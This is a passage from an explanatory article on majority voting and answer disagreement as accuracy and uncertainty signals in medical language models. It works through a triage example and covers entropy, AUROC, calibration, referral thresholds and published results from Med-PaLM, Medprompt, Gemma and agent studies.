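# Majority voting and answer disagreement as uncertainty signals in medical AI

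## How repeated answers are collected, counted and scored

A large language model may give different answers when asked the same clinical question several times. Majority voting selects the most common answer instead of relying on a single one. Answer disagreement is how much the answers differ, and it can serve as a warning. When disagreement is large, a system withholds the model's answer or flags it so that a clinician decides. Researchers call this step referral, abstention or deferral.

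A warning is needed because a model can state an answer confidently while the probabilities behind it are uncertain, as Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*. Researchers broadly agree on how to collect and count repeated answers, but they differ on whether voting makes medical answers more accurate, whether disagreement between answers reveals the errors that matter, and whether either benefit justifies asking many times.

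Suppose a patient describes symptoms to a triage service, and a model must choose among the emergency department, a same-day clinic and care at home. The service asks the model the same question in ten separate runs. The runs are independent, so the model has no access to its answers from the other runs. It chooses the emergency department in seven runs, the clinic in two and home care in one.

### Why the runs differ

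A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). This product shrinks quickly as answers get longer. If each of 100 tokens had a probability of 0.99, the chance of getting exactly that text would be about 0.37.

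Most differences between repeated answers are only in wording, but some change the conclusion. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model given identical instructions sometimes says that the cancer drug sotorasib targets the G12C form of the protein KRAS, which is correct, and sometimes says that it targets the G12D form, which is wrong.

Temperature is the setting that controls how spread out the draws are. The model gives each token i a raw score uᵢ, and the temperature t enters when the software turns scores into probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the formula:

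p(i) = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens that are already most likely. Suppose, for simplicity, that the triage answer were a single draw with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1. These would become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at temperature 2. The same model with the same scores would give "emergency department" as its answer in about nine runs out of ten at temperature 0.5 and about five out of ten at temperature 2. Levels of agreement are therefore comparable only when the temperature is the same.

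Software can also remove unlikely tokens before drawing. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. In the triage example, a total of 0.9 would remove home care and leave the other two options with probabilities of 0.78 and 0.22. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with this cut-off and a cap of 50 candidate tokens, and did not find their results particularly sensitive to such details.

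Many recent models do not let users adjust the sampling settings. Han and colleagues used temperature 1.0 throughout because the reasoning models in their comparison, which work through a problem at length before answering, allow no other value. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature and the cut-off settings. The provider then determines how much repeated answers vary, so a hospital that has tuned a referral rule to one model version has reason to check it again on the next.

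At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so every run should produce the same text, but in practice the runs differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computer arithmetic rounds, a different order gives a slightly different total, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. One prompt, run 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 distinct texts, all identical for their first 102 tokens. With arithmetic that did not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. Variation caused by server load is a poor measure of how the model's probabilities are distributed, which is a good reason to collect runs at a temperature above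 zero.

### From ten runs to a number

The majority answer in the triage example is the emergency department. When a model writes out its reasoning in each run and the system keeps only the most common final answer, the procedure is called self-consistency. Rules for close splits vary. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) requires a strict majority and counts a tie as an error. Under such a rule, a 4/3/3 split yields no valid answer, whereas plain self-consistency would choose the option with four votes.

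The agreement share is the fraction of runs that give the most common answer:

agreement share = 7 / 10 = 0.7

This number does not depend on how the other three runs divide. Had all three chosen the clinic, the share would still be 0.7. Answer entropy does depend on it. For each answer a, let p(a) be the fraction of runs that give it. Then:

H = −Σ p(a) × log₂ p(a)

For the triage runs, the emergency department contributes 0.7 × 0.515 = 0.360, the clinic 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.464 and home care 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.332, so the entropy H is about 1.16 bits. Entropy is zero when every run agrees and, with three options, reaches its maximum of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits when the runs split evenly. A 7/3/0 split has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so entropy distinguishes it from 7/2/1, even though both have an agreement share of 0.7.

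Because the maximum grows with the number of options, Han and colleagues rescale entropy to run from 0 (complete scatter) to 1 (complete agreement):

normalised score = 1 − H / log₂ k

Here k is the number of options. The triage runs score 1 − 1.16 / 1.58 ≈ 0.27. If the service had offered five destinations and the model had never chosen the extra two, the same ten runs would score 0.50, so scores are hard to compare when the number of options differs. The formula also requires a fixed set of options, so when a model answers in free text, someone must first group the answers that mean the same thing.

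Neither the agreement share nor the entropy reflects what the options are. If two runs recommended home care and one the clinic, instead of the reverse, both measures would stay the same. A nurse would probably find that split more worrying, since home care differs much more from the emergency department than the clinic does.

Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of how often a model gives a particular answer. If its true chance of answering "emergency department" is 0.7, the observed share has a standard error of about 0.14, so getting that answer six or eight times would be unremarkable. Unanimity is also less conclusive than it looks, because a model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time will produce ten identical answers in about 35% of ten-run sets. Published studies use similar numbers of runs. Wang and colleagues take eight per round, Farquhar and colleagues ten, and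 Han and colleagues twenty.

### One set of runs, two uses

The ten triage runs can provide both an answer and an indication of how far to trust it. The choice of answer depends only on which one is most frequent, so splits of 10/0/0, 7/2/1 and 4/3/3 all send the patient to the emergency department. Voting can raise accuracy because when mistakes are scattered across different answers, the right answer tends to be the most frequent. But the vote discards the size of the lead, which is needed to judge how far to trust the answer.

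Majority voting and using disagreement to flag unreliable answers can succeed or fail separately. Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, with ten samples per question from models that anyone can download and run locally. Voting changed accuracy by 0.15 of a percentage point. Withholding the half of the questions with the least agreement raised accuracy on the other half by 4.3 to 10.3 points, depending on the dataset, and beat withholding a random half every time. These results are not directly comparable, because voting still answers every question, while somebody has to deal with the withheld half.

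### Ranking, calibration and coverage

Researchers need questions with known answers to judge a trust signal. Suppose the triage service tests its model on ten patients, running it ten times for each. The majority answer is right for six patients, with agreement shares of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. It is wrong for the other four, with shares of 1.0, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The patient from the running example is the one with a right majority answer and a share of 0.7.

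**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher trust score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ties count as one half, as *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) states. This rule matters here because ten runs allow so few distinct shares. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has the higher share in 17 pairs, the two tie in 3, and the wrong answer has the higher share in 4, the AUROC is (17 + 1.5) / 24 ≈ 0.77.

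Results from Han and colleagues show that voting can fail to improve accuracy even when agreement helps rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. For Gemini-3-Pro, a vote over twenty runs got 68 of 94 cases right, compared with 70 for the first run alone, yet the agreement share had an AUROC of 0.79. For Claude-4.5-Sonnet, voting raised the number of correct cases from 46 to 52, but the AUROC was only 0.67. With 94 cases, the intervals around these AUROCs overlap, so it is uncertain which model's is higher.

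An AUROC also depends on which answer is checked for correctness. Han and colleagues test the agreement share against the correctness of the majority answer. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* tests it against the correctness of a separate answer generated without random sampling. This choice can affect the result. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), one small model's agreement on hard science questions had a correlation of 0.21 with the correctness of the majority answer. Its correlation with the accuracy of individual runs was only 0.12, which could not be distinguished from zero.

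**Calibration** is how closely stated confidence matches the proportion of answers that are correct. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. Of the ten patients, the six with shares of 0.8 or more form one group, with an average share of 0.93 and an accuracy of 0.83, a gap of 0.10. The other four have an average share of 0.625 and an accuracy of 0.25, a gap of 0.375. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.21. With a separate group for each distinct share it would be 0.29, so the result depends partly on the grouping. The Brier score doesn't use groups. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which is 0.225 here. Lower values are better for both measures.

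A signal can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose five right answers each have a vote share of 1.0 and five wrong ones each have 0.9. The AUROC is 1, because every right answer outranks every wrong one. But if the shares are read as probabilities, the five wrong answers each appear to have a 90% chance of being right, and the calibration error is 0.45. The reverse can also happen. If every answer has a share of 0.6 and 60% of them are right, calibration is perfect but the AUROC is 0.5.

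AUROC depends only on how the scores rank cases, which is why Han and colleagues got identical values from raw and normalised entropy. The triage runs have an agreement share of 0.7 and a normalised score of 0.27, but neither should be read as a probability without checking it against past cases. A service with enough such cases can adjust its scores to match observed accuracy, though an adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order cannot improve a poor ranking.

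**Coverage** and **selective risk** describe what happens once the service sets a threshold. Coverage is the fraction of cases that the system answers without referral, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. For the ten patients:

| Answer only if the agreement share is at least | Coverage | Wrong among answered | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
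| 0.8 | 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| no threshold | 100% | 4 of 10 | 40% |

A threshold of 0.8 cuts the error rate from 40% to 17% but results in four referrals, including the patient from the running example, for whom the answer was right. The strictest threshold is worse than the middle one because it discards good answers and keeps a unanimous error, a wrong answer that every run gives. Wang and colleagues also note that answering more questions can lower the error rate among those answered.

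Some studies report accuracy, the complement of selective risk. Farquhar and colleagues use "rejection accuracy", which is the accuracy on a chosen percentage of the most confident answers. In the table, it is 83% at 60% coverage. These measures also work for signals that don't require repeated answers. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) applies coverage and error rate to the probability a model assigns to its chosen option, which takes only one run to obtain.

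### Where the test cases come from

Much of the evidence comes from exam questions, which are plentiful and have answer keys. Wang and colleagues use questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU-Pro. Cases with images are scarcer. Han and colleagues began with 330 quizzes from a Korean ultrasound society and kept the 94 that were multiple-choice, each with a short clinical note and typically three or four images.

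Other tests simulate clinical decisions from hospital records. Eryılmaz and colleagues include MIMIC-IV-ED, a set of emergency department records from which the model must predict the patient's disposition, or where the patient goes next. This test is the closest of these to the triage example. Unlike an exam question, which has one intended answer, a disposition records what one department did on one day. Another competent clinician might have chosen differently, so some of what counts as model error may be reasonable disagreement with the record.

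## The view that majority voting makes medical answers more accurate

Support for majority voting began with results on school mathematics. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) reported that Google's PaLM model solved 56.5% of a set of grade-school word problems when it wrote one solution to each, and 74.4% when it wrote 40 solutions to each and gave the most common answer. Supporters expect voting to improve accuracy in medicine too. Within a year Google had applied the method to medical exams, and Microsoft later did the same.

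### How self-consistency works

The method needs no extra training and no second model. It has four steps:

1. Write a prompt with a few worked examples, each with its reasoning spelled out, and add the new question.
2. Sample m outputs at a temperature above zero. Output i contains a line of reasoning rᵢ and a final answer aᵢ.
3. Throw away the reasoning and keep the answer, for instance the text after "The answer is".
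4. Return the answer a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(aᵢ = a) is one if output i gave the answer a and zero if it did not.

Wang, Wei and colleagues sampled 40 answers per question (m = 40), repeated the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results. They expected errors to scatter because they hypothesized that a hard problem usually has several valid ways to reach its one right answer. Correct lines of reasoning would then agree on the answer even when their steps differ, while mistaken ones would produce different answers.

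Discarding the reasoning in step 3 can change the answer. Suppose a model has six possible lines of reasoning about a triage patient. One has a probability of 0.25 and leads to the same-day clinic. The other five have a probability of 0.15 each and all lead to the emergency department. A system that always follows the likeliest line sends the patient to the clinic, but a vote will usually choose the emergency department because the lines that lead there have a combined probability of 0.75.

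Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried giving more weight to outputs to which the model assigned higher probabilities. This made almost no difference on the word problems (74.1% against 74.4% for a plain count), because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. On arithmetic tasks, voting improved the smallest of the four models by roughly 3 to 7 points and larger ones often by more than 10.

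### When a vote beats a single run

Take a question with two options and suppose that each run has a probability p of being right. Five independent runs produce a right majority when three, four or five of them are right:

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which runs are the right ones. For p = 0.60 the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.68. For p = 0.40 the total is 0.32. The same calculation for other numbers of runs gives:

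| Chance that one run is right | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 | Vote of 11 | Very many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 | 1 |

Majority voting strengthens whatever tendency the model already has. With enough runs, it returns the model's most likely answer every time, whether that answer is right or wrong.

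An exam mixes questions of both kinds. If a model has a 0.60 chance of answering correctly on 70% of the questions and a 0.40 chance on the rest, it scores 54% on average in a single run, 57% with a vote of five, and close to 70% with a very large number of votes. More runs cannot raise the score above 70%, because that is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the average score stays at 50% regardless of the number of runs.

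With more than two options, the right answer can win the vote even if each run is less than 50% likely to choose it. Suppose a question has four options, and each run has a 0.40 chance of being right, with the other 0.60 split evenly among the three wrong answers. A vote of five runs, with ties broken at random, is then right 51% of the time. If the whole 0.60 falls on one wrong answer, the vote is right 32% of the time, as in the two-option case. The method therefore depends on the assumption that errors scatter across the wrong answers, which fails when one wrong diagnosis is tempting.

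*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that majority voting can select the right answer even when a model is right only 30% of the time, if its errors are diverse. The book also states that accuracy improves steadily with more runs, but this holds only for questions on which the right answer is the most common one. On hard questions, a wrong answer can often be the most common. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on 198 difficult science problems, none of them clinical cases, and found that voting made results worse on 56.6% of the problems for one model family and 65.7% for another. A pre-registered test on 151 held-out problems confirmed the effect.

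### Voting in Med-PaLM, Med-PaLM 2 and Medprompt

In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) applied self-consistency to medical exam questions as part of Google's Med-PaLM project. They sampled 11 reasoned answers per question from Flan-PaLM, the general model on which they built Med-PaLM, and took the most common answer. On MedQA, which has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 67.6%, which they called a strong improvement. The previous best result was 50.3%.

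The follow-up paper, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023), added a second stage to self-consistency for Med-PaLM 2, a method it called ensemble refinement. The model first writes 11 explanations with answers, as in self-consistency. It then receives the question again with all 11 texts and writes an improved explanation and answer. This second step is repeated 33 times, and the most common answer is final. Unlike a plain vote, which counts well-argued and careless answers equally, ensemble refinement lets the model weigh the arguments before the vote, but it requires 44 outputs per question. The second-stage answers all draw on the same 11 texts, so a mistake that dominates those texts can influence all 33 answers.

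The two Google projects reported these accuracies, in per cent:

| Test | Flan-PaLM, no written reasoning | Flan-PaLM, one reasoned run | Flan-PaLM, vote of 11 | Med-PaLM 2, no written reasoning | Med-PaLM 2, vote of 11 | Med-PaLM 2, ensemble refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 60.3 | 60.3 | 67.6 | 79.7 | 83.7 | 85.4 |
| MedMCQA | 56.5 | 53.6 | 57.6 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 72.3 |
| PubMedQA | 79.0 | 77.2 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 74.0 | 75.0 |

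Voting raised Flan-PaLM's accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions, by 4.0 points over a single reasoned run but only 1.1 points over an answer without reasoning. The gains differ because asking the model to reason had lowered its accuracy by 2.9 points. The 1.1-point gain is the relevant one for a hospital choosing between one quick answer and a vote.

PubMedQA gives the model a research abstract and asks for a yes, no or maybe. Accuracy fell on this test in both projects, though part of the loss seems to come from the reasoning prompt rather than the vote. After Singhal, Tu and colleagues improved the prompt, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.8% in one run and 81.8% with a vote of 11. The test has only 500 questions, so that two-point gain is ten questions. A single human rater scores 78%, so many of the model's remaining "errors" are probably disagreements with the answer key.

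Ensemble refinement beat plain voting on eight of Med-PaLM 2's nine multiple-choice tests. Most margins were small, and the largest, 4.4 points in anatomy, amounts to about six questions.

Microsoft's Medprompt, a prompting strategy for GPT-4, addressed a different weakness. A model may favour an option because of its position in the list. If GPT-4 favours option A, and the same wrong answer is listed as A in every run, voting amplifies the bias. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) shuffled the options before each of five runs and counted votes by the content of the option instead of its letter. The bias then favours a different answer in each run, and voting can remove the resulting scattered errors.

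Medprompt reached 90.2% on MedQA, against 81.4% for GPT-4 with five fixed examples. Nori, Lee and colleagues credited 2.2 points to the shuffled vote, 2.2 to examples and 3.4 to written reasoning. They added the components one at a time and warned that the order affects how much credit each gets. The shuffled vote's 2.2 points combine the effects of shuffling and voting, so the gain from voting alone is unknown. Increasing the runs from 5 to 11 and the examples from 5 to 20 together raised the score by only 0.4 of a point.

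OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024 and trained to reason at length before it answers, soon outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, found that it scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt and no vote. Adding five examples to the prompt made it less accurate. Voting was the only Medprompt component that still helped, and a shuffled vote raised o1-preview's accuracy on every benchmark they tried. This is good evidence that voting can help a reasoning model, but moving from GPT-4 to o1-preview improved accuracy far more than voting had improved GPT-4's.

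### Five runs from small and large open models

The most detailed recent results for voting come from models that a hospital could run on its own hardware. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, tested Google's Gemma-3 with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the medically trained MedGemma in the two larger sizes. Each model answered every question directly, then with one line of reasoning at temperature 0.2, then by a vote of five reasoned runs at temperature 0.7, with ties broken at random. The answers were graded by a second language model, whose grades matched a human grader's on 198 of 200 answers.

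The largest test, MIRAGE, has 7,663 questions from five sources, and the models received no supporting text. The second, PubMedQA, has 1,000 questions, and the table shows results for models that could read the abstract. Accuracy is in per cent, with margins of error of ±1.2 points for MIRAGE and ±2.9 for PubMedQA.

| Model | MIRAGE, direct | MIRAGE, one reasoned run | MIRAGE, vote of 5 | PubMedQA, direct | PubMedQA, one reasoned run | PubMedQA, vote of 5 |
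|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 59.9 | 61.7 | 76.9 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 75.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 55.3 | 58.4 | 61.2 | 60.0 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 47.2 | 46.6 | 49.2 | 73.1 | 56.2 | 74.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 44.1 | 40.2 | 41.7 | 60.3 | 64.7 | 70.1 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 34.6 | 27.7 | 27.3 | 58.5 | 58.6 | 63.1 |

On MIRAGE, majority voting raised MedGemma 27B's accuracy by 15.2 points over a single run with reasoning, while no other model gained as much as 3 points. The two smallest models were more accurate when they answered directly, without reasoning, than when they reasoned and voted. Repeating the five-run vote changed accuracy by only about half a point, so chance in which runs were drawn doesn't explain MedGemma's large gain.

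With the abstract in the prompt, the pattern reversed: the smaller models gained accuracy and MedGemma 27B did not. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula explain both patterns by the information available to the model. Voting needs runs that are good but variable. Without supporting text, a model with 1 billion parameters often lacks the relevant fact, so its runs don't converge on the right answer. With the abstract, even a small model can usually find the answer, though not reliably, and voting corrects the occasional misreading. A large model reads the abstract correctly most of the time, so voting has few errors to correct.

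This explanation fits the arithmetic, and the results on PubMedQA without the abstract support it. Voting beat a single reasoned run for all five models in that test, but it mostly recovered accuracy that reasoning had lost. MedGemma 27B, for example, scored 43.3% when it answered directly, 35.3% with a single reasoned run and 42.1% by vote.

The third test had 655 questions from Israeli specialist exams, which the models are less likely to have seen in training. With voting, MedGemma 27B rose from 54.5% to 57.3%, a gain within the ±4.1-point margin of error, and Gemma-3 27B fell slightly. Only the 1-billion-parameter model clearly improved on a single reasoned run, from 21.5% to 31.2%, but it had already scored 28.4% when answering directly. No model reached the 65% pass mark with voting.

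The 15-point gain on MIRAGE therefore stands out, and there are reasons not to expect it elsewhere. If every run is right 61.7% of the time on four-option questions, a vote of five can reach at most about 83%, and only if every question is equally uncertain and errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. MedGemma 27B achieved roughly 70% of the largest possible gain, so on a great many questions its answers must have varied between runs while favoring the correct option. A model that consistently gives the right answer to some questions and the same wrong answer to others would gain much less.

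The single runs may also have been unusually weak, because the models typically wrote only 100 to 200 tokens of reasoning. When Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula made MedGemma 27B continue a single line of reasoning to at least 1,024 tokens, it scored 80.1% on MIRAGE, more than the vote. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports 84.7% for the same model in one run on a different mix of exam questions. That mix included the abstracts for PubMedQA, which made it easier in one respect, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Still, the vote probably made up in part for reasoning that was too short.

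Temperature also complicates the comparison, because the single runs used 0.2 and the votes used 0.7. On PubMedQA, MedGemma 4B recovered from 56.2% with a single run to 74.3% with voting. If five runs are each right 56.2% of the time on three-option questions, voting can raise accuracy to about 72% at most, no matter how accuracy varies between questions. The reported figure is above that limit, though the difference is within the margin of error. The runs at 0.7 may have been better than the single run at 0.2, in which case voting would explain only part of the gain. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula did not test other temperatures, and they list this as a limitation, along with testing only one family of models.

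### Voting on recent models

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, recommend that clinicians write one detailed prompt, submit it three to five times, take the majority answer and check it against guidelines and expert judgement. In their example, a model rates a 75-year-old woman's risk of hospital readmission within 30 days as low, moderate or high. She has heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, and was recently in hospital. The answer is "high" in four of five runs, which they treat as a reason for more confidence. They also warn that a consensus may reflect the model's bias.

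The clinician has to start a new conversation for each submission to keep the runs independent. Even then, the expected benefit is modest. If the model gets a two-option question right 60% of the time, taking the majority answer from three to five runs raises accuracy by five to eight percentage points. If the model gets it right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy by the same amount, and the clinician cannot tell from the votes alone which kind of question it is.

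Majority voting has less room to improve the accuracy of recent models, at least on MedQA, the best-known exam. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, both released in mid-2026, each scored 94.7% in single runs by Nananukul and Kejriwal. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports 95.84% for GPT-5. o1-preview had already reached 96.0% in 2024, and Nori, Usuyama and colleagues suspected even then that scores had hit a ceiling, because some MedQA questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. When the key is wrong, a majority vote is marked correct only if the model most often gives the same wrong answer.

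Other tests leave more room for improvement. Nananukul and Kejriwal's best single-run scores were 83.8% on MedMCQA and 81.6% on PubMedQA. They tested voting across different models but not across repeated runs of the same model, so their results do not show whether self-consistency would raise these scores.

Even when a model has room for improvement, majority voting cannot help if the model gives the same answer every time. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* tested several models on 60 ethics cases, running each case three times. GPT-5 gave the same recommendation in all three runs for 57 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for all 59 cases where it gave a usable answer. A vote could have changed GPT-5's answer in at most three cases and Claude's in none. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller and older model, was also perfectly consistent, so such consistency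 is not a sign of competence.

Majority voting does not always improve accuracy, even when a model's answers vary. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini rated the reliability of published studies five times, and the five ratings were identical in only 62% of 1,019 assessments. At least one of the five matched the human consensus exactly in 78% of cases, but voting discards the right rating when it is in the minority. Taking the majority had little effect on performance, and the results for Gemini-3 were similar.

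In the ultrasound quizzes, Han and colleagues found a statistically significant gain for Claude-4.5-Sonnet but no significant change for GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro or GPT-4o. Voting made almost no difference in the tests by Eryılmaz and colleagues. The main contrary evidence is the positive result for o1-preview, which came from votes with shuffled options. The null results for GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3 came from repeating the same request, so any bias from its wording or order remained in every run. Shuffling may explain part of the difference, but a fair test would give the same model the same questions with and without it.

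## The view that disagreement should decide which answers a clinician checks

Supporters of this view think the most useful result of repeated sampling is how much the answers differ, which a majority vote discards. Eryılmaz and colleagues call this disagreement an "essentially free reliability signal" and recommend it as a triage filter, "never as a certificate of correctness". It is free only for a service that already samples several answers for a vote, because other services would need extra runs.

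The idea dates from the introduction of self-consistency. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that on grade-school word problems, the share of runs agreeing with the majority answer was highly correlated with accuracy. They suggested that low agreement could signal low confidence, giving a model some ability to "know when it doesn't know". Singhal, Azizi and colleagues applied the argument to medicine, saying that a clinical system should withhold answers that are unlikely to be true and defer to experts or other sources.

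This view requires only that the model's errors come with disagreement more often than its right answers do, so that clinicians find more errors per hour than they would by checking cases at random. Unlike the case for voting, it does not require the model's answers to improve. Clinicians can rarely check every answer. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* that busy clinicians who must verify every case develop alert fatigue and start dismissing warnings by reflex.

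### The referral procedure

Referral by disagreement has four steps:

1. Collect several independent runs on the case.
2. Score how far the answers agree, using the agreement share, the entropy or another measure.
3. Compare the score with a threshold chosen in advance, ideally on past cases with known answers.
4. Release the answer if the score reaches the threshold. Otherwise, send the case to a clinician.

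The choice of threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose that a review costs c, that a wrong answer nobody reviews costs h, and that a reviewer always catches the error. If the answer has a probability p of being right, referral is worthwhile when:

(1 − p) × h > c

If missing an error is 50 times as bad as reviewing a case, the service should refer every case with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. This calculation needs a calibrated probability, and a raw agreement score is not one. Researchers usually choose either the fraction of cases to release or the accuracy that the released answers must reach, then use past results to set the threshold.

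A single threshold may not suit every answer. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models sort 300 patient messages into self-care, a routine visit, urgent review and emergency care. Labels that two different models agreed on were reliable for self-care but not for urgent review. They conclude that an answer should not be released automatically because the models agree. Their test compared two models instead of repeated runs of one, but a service can easily add the same precaution to step 4 by setting a separate threshold for each possible answer or by always referring some answers to a clinician.

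### The first medical test

Singhal, Azizi and colleagues tested referral in 2022, in the same project that applied voting to medical exams. They ran the 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM 41 times on each MedQA question, with written reasoning. They used the number of runs that matched the chosen answer as a confidence score and withheld the answers with the lowest scores. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose as they withheld more, reaching 82.5% with 45% withheld. With nothing withheld, a vote of 11 runs had scored 67.6%.

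The MedQA test set has 1,273 questions. If a vote of 41 runs would also have scored about 67.6%, the model was wrong on about 412 of them. It answered 700 questions and got about 123 wrong, so the 573 answers it withheld included about 290 errors and 283 right answers. Withholding therefore caught about 70% of the errors, compared with the 45% expected from withholding the same number at random.

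Agreement was clearly informative, but more than one in six released answers were still wrong, far too many for clinical use. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues called the analysis preliminary. Exam questions also supply all the facts needed to answer them, while a clinician usually has to gather those facts.

### An agent that takes a history and orders tests

The most detailed test of referral so far uses simulated consultations. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) built a medical agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps and can use tools. It runs entirely on a hospital's own hardware, so patient records never leave the building.

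In each consultation, one language model plays the patient and another plays the physician. The patient model uses the main complaint, a summary of the history and, where available, a medication list from a real record. The physician model questions the patient and can request examination findings, blood and urine results, and microbiology and radiology reports, all as text. The consultation ends when the physician model submits one diagnosis with its reasoning, or after ten turns.

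The main test set, MIRA-v2, has 551 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had one of seven conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the colon), pancreatitis, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism or a urinary tract infection. A separate language model graded each diagnosis against the one in the record.

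Zhang and colleagues ran every case five times with GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, at a temperature of 0.01. At a temperature that low, five answers to an exam question would probably be nearly identical. A consultation leaves more room for runs to diverge, because asking a different second question or ordering a different scan can change everything that follows.

The final diagnoses are free text, so the researchers could not simply count matching options. They passed each diagnosis through MiniLM, a small model that turns a phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Phrases with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures the similarity, with 1 for the same direction. The consistency score is the average similarity over all pairs of runs:

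s = [2 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Here N is the number of runs and eᵢ is the embedding of the diagnosis from run i. Any negative average counts as zero.

Suppose four runs end in "acute appendicitis" and one in "diverticulitis", and the similarity between the two phrases is 0.5. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, six match exactly and four do not, so the score is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.80. A 3/2 split would score 0.70.

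Unlike the agreement share, this score depends on what the answers are, but it compares their language, not their clinical consequences. If the two phrases had a similarity of 0.75, the 4/1 split would score 0.90 and could pass as consistent even though one answer differed. Conversely, five answers that name the same disease in different words can score below 0.90.

### Consistency compared with token probability

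The agent diagnosed 499 of the 551 cases correctly. The consistency score had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for token probability (P = 0.0011 for the difference). Consistency was also the best signal for the final diagnosis with each of three other models.

Zhang and colleagues calculated token probability as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the words in the diagnosis:

exp[(1/k) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ)]

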